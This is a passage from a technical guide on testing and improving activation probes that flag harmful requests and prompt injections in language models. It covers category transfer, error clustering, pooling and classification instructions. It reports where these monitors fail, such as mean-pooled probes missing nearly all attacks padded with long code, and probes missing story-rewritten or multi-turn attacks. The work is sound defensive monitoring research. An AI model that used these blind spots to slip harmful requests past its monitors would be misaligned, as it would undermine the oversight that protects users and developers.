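Training and testing on different datasets prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising which dataset an example came from. With all 14 BeaverTails categories, the matrix has 196 cells, so patterns across whole rows and columns are more reliable than single values.

### What category directions show

Two studies trained a direction for each category but did not publish a matrix of this kind. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), the subconcept probing study whose HarmBench results came up earlier, covered 55 subcategories, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The data for each probe were ten harmful questions from CatQA and ten Alpaca instructions, split into training, validation and test sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, mean test accuracy was 0.89 for probes on the residual stream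 and 0.90 for probes on the attention output, the part of a layer's update that brings in information from other tokens.

Shah and colleagues tested the probes on new datasets by taking the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt. On 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school maths problems, mean accuracy fell to 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream. Labelling every prompt safe would have given an accuracy of 0.50.

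The test accuracy of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems. With only two test prompts per subcategory (a tenth of 20), accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. But every subcategory scored above 84%, so accuracy was probably measured per token. If the split was also by token, parts of the same prompt were in both the training and test data. Accuracy also hardly differed between subcategories, so a category table from these test data would not have shown that accuracy would drop on HarmBench.

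The 55 directions were nearly the same. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a harmfulness subspace with very few dimensions. But all 55 probes used Alpaca instructions as their benign class, so the common direction may partly represent the difference between CatQA questions and Alpaca instructions. When Shah and colleagues clustered the directions, the clusters matched CatQA's broader categories no better than chance.

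The highest-scoring words also suggest that these probes are not very specific. Shah and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring words in a set of 300 other texts. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", so a high score from the weapons probe is poor evidence that a prompt is about weapons.

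Few studies report results by category for probes on BeaverTails. Khatri and colleagues, for example, give only overall figures. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace studied the seven most common BeaverTails categories in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. For each category, they computed a class-mean direction from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 Alpaca prompts, then tested it on about 150 new prompts of each kind.

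AUROC was very high in every category, even at the start of training, when the model's weights were still random. The directions must have relied on features such as which words occur in each dataset. Maruyama and Pace then used a language model to paraphrase the test prompts. On early versions of the probed model, AUROC in some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed near the maximum even with random weights, so some other superficial difference must remain in those prompts.

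A category table for BeaverTails against Alpaca could make privacy look like one of the probe's strengths when it is only one of the easiest categories to recognise from surface features. Repeating the test on a randomly initialised copy of the model is a useful check for this. When Maruyama and Pace used harmful prompts and harmless rewrites with the same structure, AUROC started near chance and rose during training, as expected if the direction comes to depend on meaning.

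The seven directions did not merge into one. Those for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent unethical behaviour and violence stayed close together, while the privacy direction remained the furthest from the rest. Some of this pattern was already present with random weights, so it partly reflects vocabulary.

A transfer matrix directly measures whether a probe trained on violence transfers to drugs but not to privacy. The angles between directions don't establish this, because ordinary cosine similarity can be a poor guide to transfer, as Ying and colleagues found. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a mechanism shared across harm types, but it concerns how models produce harmful answers, not how probes detect requests.

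### What fixed categories cannot reveal

Most category labels describe topics, so they miss failures that depend on how someone writes. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small text-based guard model, names two weaknesses to work on: harmless words that trigger false alarms, and harmful requests framed as roleplay. Both can occur with any topic. A tester can add labels for such features and count errors by them in the same way:

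- language
- length in tokens
- number of turns in the conversation
- attached text, code or tables
- roleplay or fiction

Some of these features will not matter much. Wiryadi (2026) translated the evaluation datasets of McKenzie and colleagues into Indonesian and tested probes trained without any Indonesian data. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma-3-12B. The drop from synthetic training data to realistic English conversations was much larger, at 6% to 13%. The result covers one language and is only weak evidence about languages that the models know less well.

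A topic can also contain both harmful requests and legitimate work on the same material. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on a set called Twin-70, with 70 requests of each kind. A table of recall by topic would show how many of the harmful ones the probe catches but not whether it lets the legitimate ones through. (The false alarms on OR-Bench prompts that only sound harmful are a related problem.)

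Harms that nobody labelled are the hardest to find. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for malicious code in the HH-RLHF red-team conversations, so a category table for those data can't include any. If such requests occur in a pool of supposedly benign messages, the test counts every correct flag as a false alarm and every miss as a correct prediction.

To find harmful prompts that the probe missed, people need to read some of the prompts it didn't flag. A random sample is unbiased but inefficient, because if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Reading the prompts on which the probe and a language-model judge disagree finds more errors, but not the harmful prompts that both miss.

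### Group the remaining errors and confirm the groups

Clustering can find failure modes among errors that none of these labels explain. The tester turns every prompt into a vector with a text-embedding model, groups similar vectors, and computes the error rate in each group. The clusters must include correct predictions too. If questions make up 60% of both missed and caught prompts, the probe is no more likely to miss a question than any other prompt.

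Harmful and benign prompts should be analysed separately, because misses and false alarms usually have different causes. Copies of the same prompt should count once. Otherwise, a single BeaverTails question that appears in 20 rows can look like a failure mode.

Label errors can also form clusters. If annotators misunderstood a rule, they will have mislabelled many similar prompts in the same way, and the probe will seem to fail on all of them. Researchers should therefore do a blind relabelling of a few prompts from each suspicious cluster before trying to explain it.

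The next step is to describe the group so that another person can identify its members without seeing the probe's scores. "Strange prompts" is too vague for this, but "harmful requests that refer to an attached text of more than 100 words" is specific enough to test.

The last step is to apply the description to the prompts set aside at the start. If the probe missed 18 of the 20 matching prompts in the first half of the data and 22 of 40 in the half set aside, the miss rate falls from 90% to 55% (interval 40% to 69%). Some fall is normal because the tester picked the group for its high error rate. If the probe misses only 20% of other harmful prompts, the failure mode is still real.

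The same annotators labelled the second half, so it may repeat their mistakes. Relabelling the matching prompts and a sample of the others keeps the tester from mistaking a labelling error for a probe failure. The tester can then edit the prompts to test the cause. If removing the attached text restores the probe's recall and the request is still harmful, the text contributed to the failures.

### Automate the search

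Slice discovery is the name for methods that search for groups with high error rates automatically. A well-known example is Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022 for images and medical data. It starts from an embedding of each input and fits a mixture model, a form of clustering in which each input belongs to each group with some probability. The probability that an input belongs to a group is proportional to

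P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ.

With γ = 0, Domino groups inputs by similarity alone. A larger γ favours groups whose inputs share a label and a classifier prediction. A group of similar inputs labelled "harmful" but predicted "benign" is a candidate failure mode. Domino then searches for a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's average. It correctly identified 36% of the 1,235 known groups in a benchmark, so its output still needs checking.

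For prompts, a text-embedding model can supply the vectors and a language model can write the descriptions. The tester gives the language model 50 missed and 50 caught harmful prompts and asks how they differ. A language model will nearly always produce a plausible answer, even for two random samples, so the tester needs to check the description. A second model sorts the prompts set aside earlier by whether they fit it, without seeing the probe's predictions. The description is useful only if the probe misses a higher share of the prompts that fit than of those that don't.

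Sparse-autoencoder features offer another way to search. For each feature, the tester calculates

share of missed prompts with the feature active − share of caught prompts with the feature active.

If a feature is active in 30% of missed harmful prompts and 15% of caught ones, whatever it responds to may be causing misses. Comparing all errors with all correct predictions could be misleading, because if most errors are misses, features that simply respond to harm will look like causes of error.

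Wiryadi used this kind of analysis to look for patterns in the probes' mistakes. On Llama, some features were 10% to 15% more common in errors than in correct predictions. These features corresponded loosely to technical infrastructure and finance. On Gemma, the autoencoder gave no useful signal. The Llama features suggest topics to test but don't show that those topics cause the errors.

Most tests also have far more features than prompts. The autoencoder that Fomin used for Llama has 131,072 features, so about 6,500 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance if none were related to errors and the test were exact. The automatic descriptions of features can also be wrong. In one of Fomin's examples, a jailbreak written entirely in English, the third-largest contribution to the probe's score came from a feature described as "Non-English/encoding".

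An autoencoder may not be necessary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple baselines did about as well. One such baseline is a logistic regression that uses a harmful prompt's length, language, format and words to predict whether the probe will miss it. If it predicts well on the prompts set aside at the start, the tester can use its largest weights to choose which errors to read first.

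## Choose probe designs and training data that transfer better, then test again

A tester who knows where a probe fails can change the probe's design, the token it uses or its training data. In published comparisons on held-out data, these changes usually add a few points of AUROC at most. Many help on one dataset and hurt on another, so every change needs a new test.

### Class means or a fitted boundary

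Sim and Park compared three ways of scoring the activation at each layer, keeping the rest of the probe the same. Class-mean distance measures whether the activation is closer to the average for harmful training prompts or the average for benign ones. Of the other two methods, one uses a fitted boundary and the other uses the most similar training prompts. The hard subset is BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. All columns except the last report AUROC.

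| Score at each layer | All seven datasets, in-distribution | Hard subset, in-distribution | Hard subset, each dataset held out | Recall at 5% false positives, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean distance | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Fitted boundary | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| Most similar prompts | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

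Fitted boundaries are clearly better on familiar data, but class-mean distance is slightly better when the hard datasets are held out. Its 0.012 lead probably comes from ToxicChat. In Sim and Park's simpler multi-layer probes, class means did much better than fitted boundaries on ToxicChat but worse on BeaverTails. Over all seven held-out datasets, the fitted boundary is slightly ahead, at 0.882 to 0.874.

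Fitting harder can transfer worse because it gives large weights to small but consistent differences in the training data. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best boundary has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the class averages. When features are uncorrelated, each weight is the class difference divided by the feature's variance. Here is an invented example:

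| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 2 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Weight in the fitted boundary | 2 | 40 |
| Weight in the class-mean direction | 2 | 0.1 |

On data like the training data, the fitted boundary has an AUROC of 0.98 and the class-mean direction 0.92. Suppose feature 2 reflects a formatting habit, and in a new dataset it no longer differs between the classes and varies four times as much. The weight of 40 turns this variation into noise, so the fitted boundary's AUROC falls to 0.63, while the class-mean direction's stays at 0.92.

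As the penalty on large weights grows, a logistic regression trained on balanced classes points closer to the class-mean direction. Intermediate penalties therefore give a compromise between the two methods, and a wide range is worth trying when choosing settings by leaving out whole training datasets.

Fomin tested a method that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the two class means. Its held-out accuracy was 76.0%, against 81.8% for logistic regression, and it did 37 points worse on LLMail. This seems to favour fitting, but the experiment doesn't test plain class means. Mahalanobis distance also uses the covariance, so it too gives large weights to features that vary little.

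### Token position

Changing only the token a probe reads can matter more than changing the layer. For Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe, reading the token at the end of the chat template instead of the end of the user's message raised recall on HarmBench by 22 points, whereas recall varied by less than 3 points across the five layers tested at the earlier position.

With the later position, the average false-positive rate over the five benign datasets fell slightly, from 6.5% to 5.9%, so the improvement on HarmBench didn't come simply from flagging more of everything. Accuracy rose on 11 of the 17 held-out datasets, fell on five and stayed the same on one.

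Yet accuracy over all prompts fell from 81.8% to 78.9%, because recall fell sharply on LLMail, which supplies almost a tenth of the prompts. If every dataset counts equally, accuracy is nearly the same at the two positions, at 80.6% and 80.9%. For a probe that only has to detect harmful requests, the end of the template looks like the better position to try first. A monitor that also has to find instructions hidden in emails needs a separate test of each position.

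The best design also varies between language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on raw activations had a held-out accuracy 7 points higher than one on sparse-autoencoder features. On Gemma-3-27B, the sparse-autoencoder probe was 8 points better.

### Pooling

For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from attention, softmax and mean pooling, with only small differences between them. The last-token probe did consistently worse. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which only the three best methods take into account. Mean pooling did best when there was little training data.

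Kramár and colleagues measured how poorly averaging can work on long texts. They used short prompts to train most of their Gemini probes and to set all the thresholds, then tested the probes on prompts padded with code repositories.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
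| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The windowed probe takes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. A short attack can then dominate one window, but a single high-scoring token has less influence than under MultiMax. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

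The two studies support different choices because the evidence of harm is in different parts of the text. Some form of averaging makes sense when harm depends on the whole conversation, but the probe needs a maximum over tokens or windows if one sentence can make a long document harmful. The test then needs long benign prompts to measure the extra false alarms that the maximum causes.

### Add a classification instruction

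Another approach is to ask the language model to classify the user's message before taking the activation for the probe. Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing introduced this in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They found that describing the task in an instruction improved GPT-4o probes on new data, but tested only a limited distribution shift within one dataset. *Prompted to Discriminate* extends this to three open models and nine held-out datasets, and compares different instructions.

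The procedure has four steps:

1. The model processes the user's message and stores the intermediate results, as it would anyway.
2. The monitor appends a 29-token instruction to start the response by naming the message's class, "malicious" or "benign". The model processes only these extra tokens.
3. The probe, trained on activations from the same position, scores the instruction's last token.
4. The system discards the instruction, and the model answers the original message as if nothing had been added.

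The table shows the average change compared with no added text, in percentage points.

| Added text | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | AUROC | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as "A" or "B" | AUROC | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | AUROC | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Read the message carefully | Recall at 1% false positives | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
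| Classify as "A" or "B" | Recall at 1% false positives | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | Recall at 1% false positives | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Meaningless labels give about the same AUROC as meaningful ones, but a monitor with few false alarms needs meaningful labels. With Llama on HarmBench, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 24% to 45% with the labels "malicious" and "benign" and fell to 4.5% with "A" and "B".

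The classification instruction raised Llama's AUROC on HarmBench from 81 to 91, one of the largest gains. Most of that gain may have little to do with classification, because asking the model to read carefully already raised AUROC to 88. On Qwen and Gemma, asking for careful reading made almost no difference to HarmBench, and the classification instruction raised AUROC by 4 and 7 points respectively. On Mosscap, asking for careful reading lowered Llama's AUROC from 83 to 63.

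David and Fomin looked for the reason in the activations. Without added text, Gemma's class-mean directions for different attack datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With a classification instruction, the average was 0.90. Directions computed without one dataset also became better at detecting that dataset's attacks, with AUROC rising from 0.74 to about 0.93. However, any added text had this effect on Gemma, and Llama started at 0.93. Closer alignment between the directions therefore doesn't explain the particular benefit of the classification instruction, or Llama's gain.

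Combining attention pooling with the instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.95 at Llama's last layer, compared with 0.94 for the instruction alone, 0.93 for pooling alone and 0.90 for a single-token probe with neither. But adding an irrelevant remark about the ocean also raised the attention probe's AUROC, from 0.928 to 0.944, while the classification instruction raised it to 0.953. A test of a new instruction should therefore include irrelevant text of about the same length for comparison. David and Fomin also advise keeping the wording general, because instructions tailored to a benchmark did worse on other kinds of prompt in a preliminary test.

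### Add examples from the target domain

A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used can help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts, then continued training on a few examples from the target datasets. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved mean AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor, Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped when there were 256 target examples.

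After this step, the target dataset is no longer held out, so a tester should also check whether the adapted probe has become worse on other datasets.

Finding the examples may take a lot of labelling. If 7% of messages are harmful, as in ToxicChat, a tester has to label about 230 random messages to find 16 harmful ones. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, the tester has to label about 160,000. Choosing messages with high probe scores is quicker, but misses the harmful messages that the probe doesn't recognise.

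Probes can also learn shortcuts from synthetic examples. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes texts, the results depended too much on particular words. They then had it write pairs with the same tone, language and approximate length, and removed the texts with the most misleading words. A classifier based on word counts was still right on 88.9% of the data, and the probes sometimes gave a serious situation a low score because of a phrase such as "minor wound".

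Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data. Their windowed probe coped with long prompts but missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, which were not in the training data. Better pooling doesn't help if the probe fails to recognise the harmful passage.

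### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to make a probe less dependent on particular datasets, testing the first six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. Changes are in percentage points of the overall held-out result.

| Fix | How it works | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Train a network to detect attacks while making it hard for a second classifier to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
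| Removing dataset directions | Delete the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the square root of size | Do the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by category | Give every attack category the same total weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing classes | Balance the weights of malicious and benign prompts, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
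| Removing shortcuts | Set 22 sparse-autoencoder features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to removing the gap between in-distribution and held-out results. The averages also hide large changes on individual datasets. Adversarial training raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.

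To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x·u)u.

Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss of 1.75 points wasn't just the effect of having fewer dimensions. The directions that identify datasets also carry information about harm. If a training set contains only AdvBench, which is all harmful, and Dolly, which is all benign, the direction between the dataset averages is also the direction between the class averages. Removing it leaves the two classes with the same average. With more datasets the overlap is only partial, but it is still a problem because 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets contain a single class.

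Reweighting can't fix this either, because it can't add a class that a dataset lacks. A more direct fix would be to write harmless requests in the style of HarmBench and put attacks into emails like Enron's, so that a dataset's style no longer predicts the label. None of the seven fixes takes this approach.

### Repeated tuning uses up a test set

A developer who trains a probe on BeaverTails and keeps every change that raises its score on ToxicChat is using ToxicChat's labels to choose the probe. After many rounds, ToxicChat serves as training data, because the developer's choices have partly fitted the probe to it.

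Some of the apparent improvement will be due to chance. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes that have no real effect, but each moves the measured AUROC by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. If the developer keeps every change that seems to help, the measured AUROC will rise by an average of 0.2 points per change, or 4 points after all 20, which is as large as the average gain from the classification instruction. Other improvements will be real but specific to ToxicChat, such as the gain from a design that suits short, casual messages.

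Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs and keep those with the lowest validation error. The winning designs improved less on the test data than their validation results suggested. The researchers attribute part of the apparent progress to lucky training runs. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues chose attention pooling based on development data, but it scored slightly below softmax pooling on the test data.

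The remedy is a final dataset that nobody uses until the design, the weights and the threshold are fixed:

1. Choose it before development starts, from a source unrelated to the other datasets.
2. Relabel it by the same definition of harm, and make sure it has enough harmful and benign prompts.
3. Write down the main measure and the result that would count as success.
4. Run the finished probe on it once and report the result, whatever it is.

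If the developer then uses that result to improve the probe, the next version needs a new final dataset. A developer who chooses class means because published results show they did well on ToxicChat has used ToxicChat indirectly, so a newly collected dataset is safer than a well-known one. One dataset only shows how the probe does on one new source, so testing on two or three unrelated datasets is much more informative.

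### Retest after a model update

A probe depends on the activations of one language model, so anything that changes those activations calls for a new test, including further training, a new chat template or storing the weights at lower precision. Tsatsos tested whether probes trained on four base models still worked on two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on another model's outputs.

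The old probes ranked prompts about as well as before. AUROC barely changed on XSTest, and on OR-Bench the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. In all eight cases, training a new probe on the successor gave a higher XSTest AUROC than reusing the old one, but the gains of 0.006 to 0.033 were small enough that reusing the old probe was a reasonable stopgap.

This is possible even though the class-mean directions had rotated by up to 35 degrees. If each class forms a round cloud of the same size and rotation is the only problem, a rotation of θ preserves cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30 degrees this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. The probes on the reasoning models kept more than this formula predicts, between 88% and 98%.

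The threshold was less reliable. At the same threshold, the probes flagged up to 68% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the reasoning models, compared with at most 42% on the base models.

After an update, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Run the same test prompts through the old and new models, including ordinary benign prompts, alarming but harmless ones, and harmful ones from several sources.
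2. Apply the old probe and threshold to both, and compare AUROC, recall and false-positive rate prompt by prompt.
3. If AUROC is unchanged but the false-positive rate has moved, set a new threshold on separate validation prompts from the new model.
4. If AUROC has fallen, train a new probe and repeat the held-out tests.

Tsatsos's results cover successors with the same architecture and tokeniser as their base model. A model trained from a different starting point needs a new probe and a full set of tests, because it can represent the same concepts along unrelated directions and its activation vectors may have a different number of dimensions.
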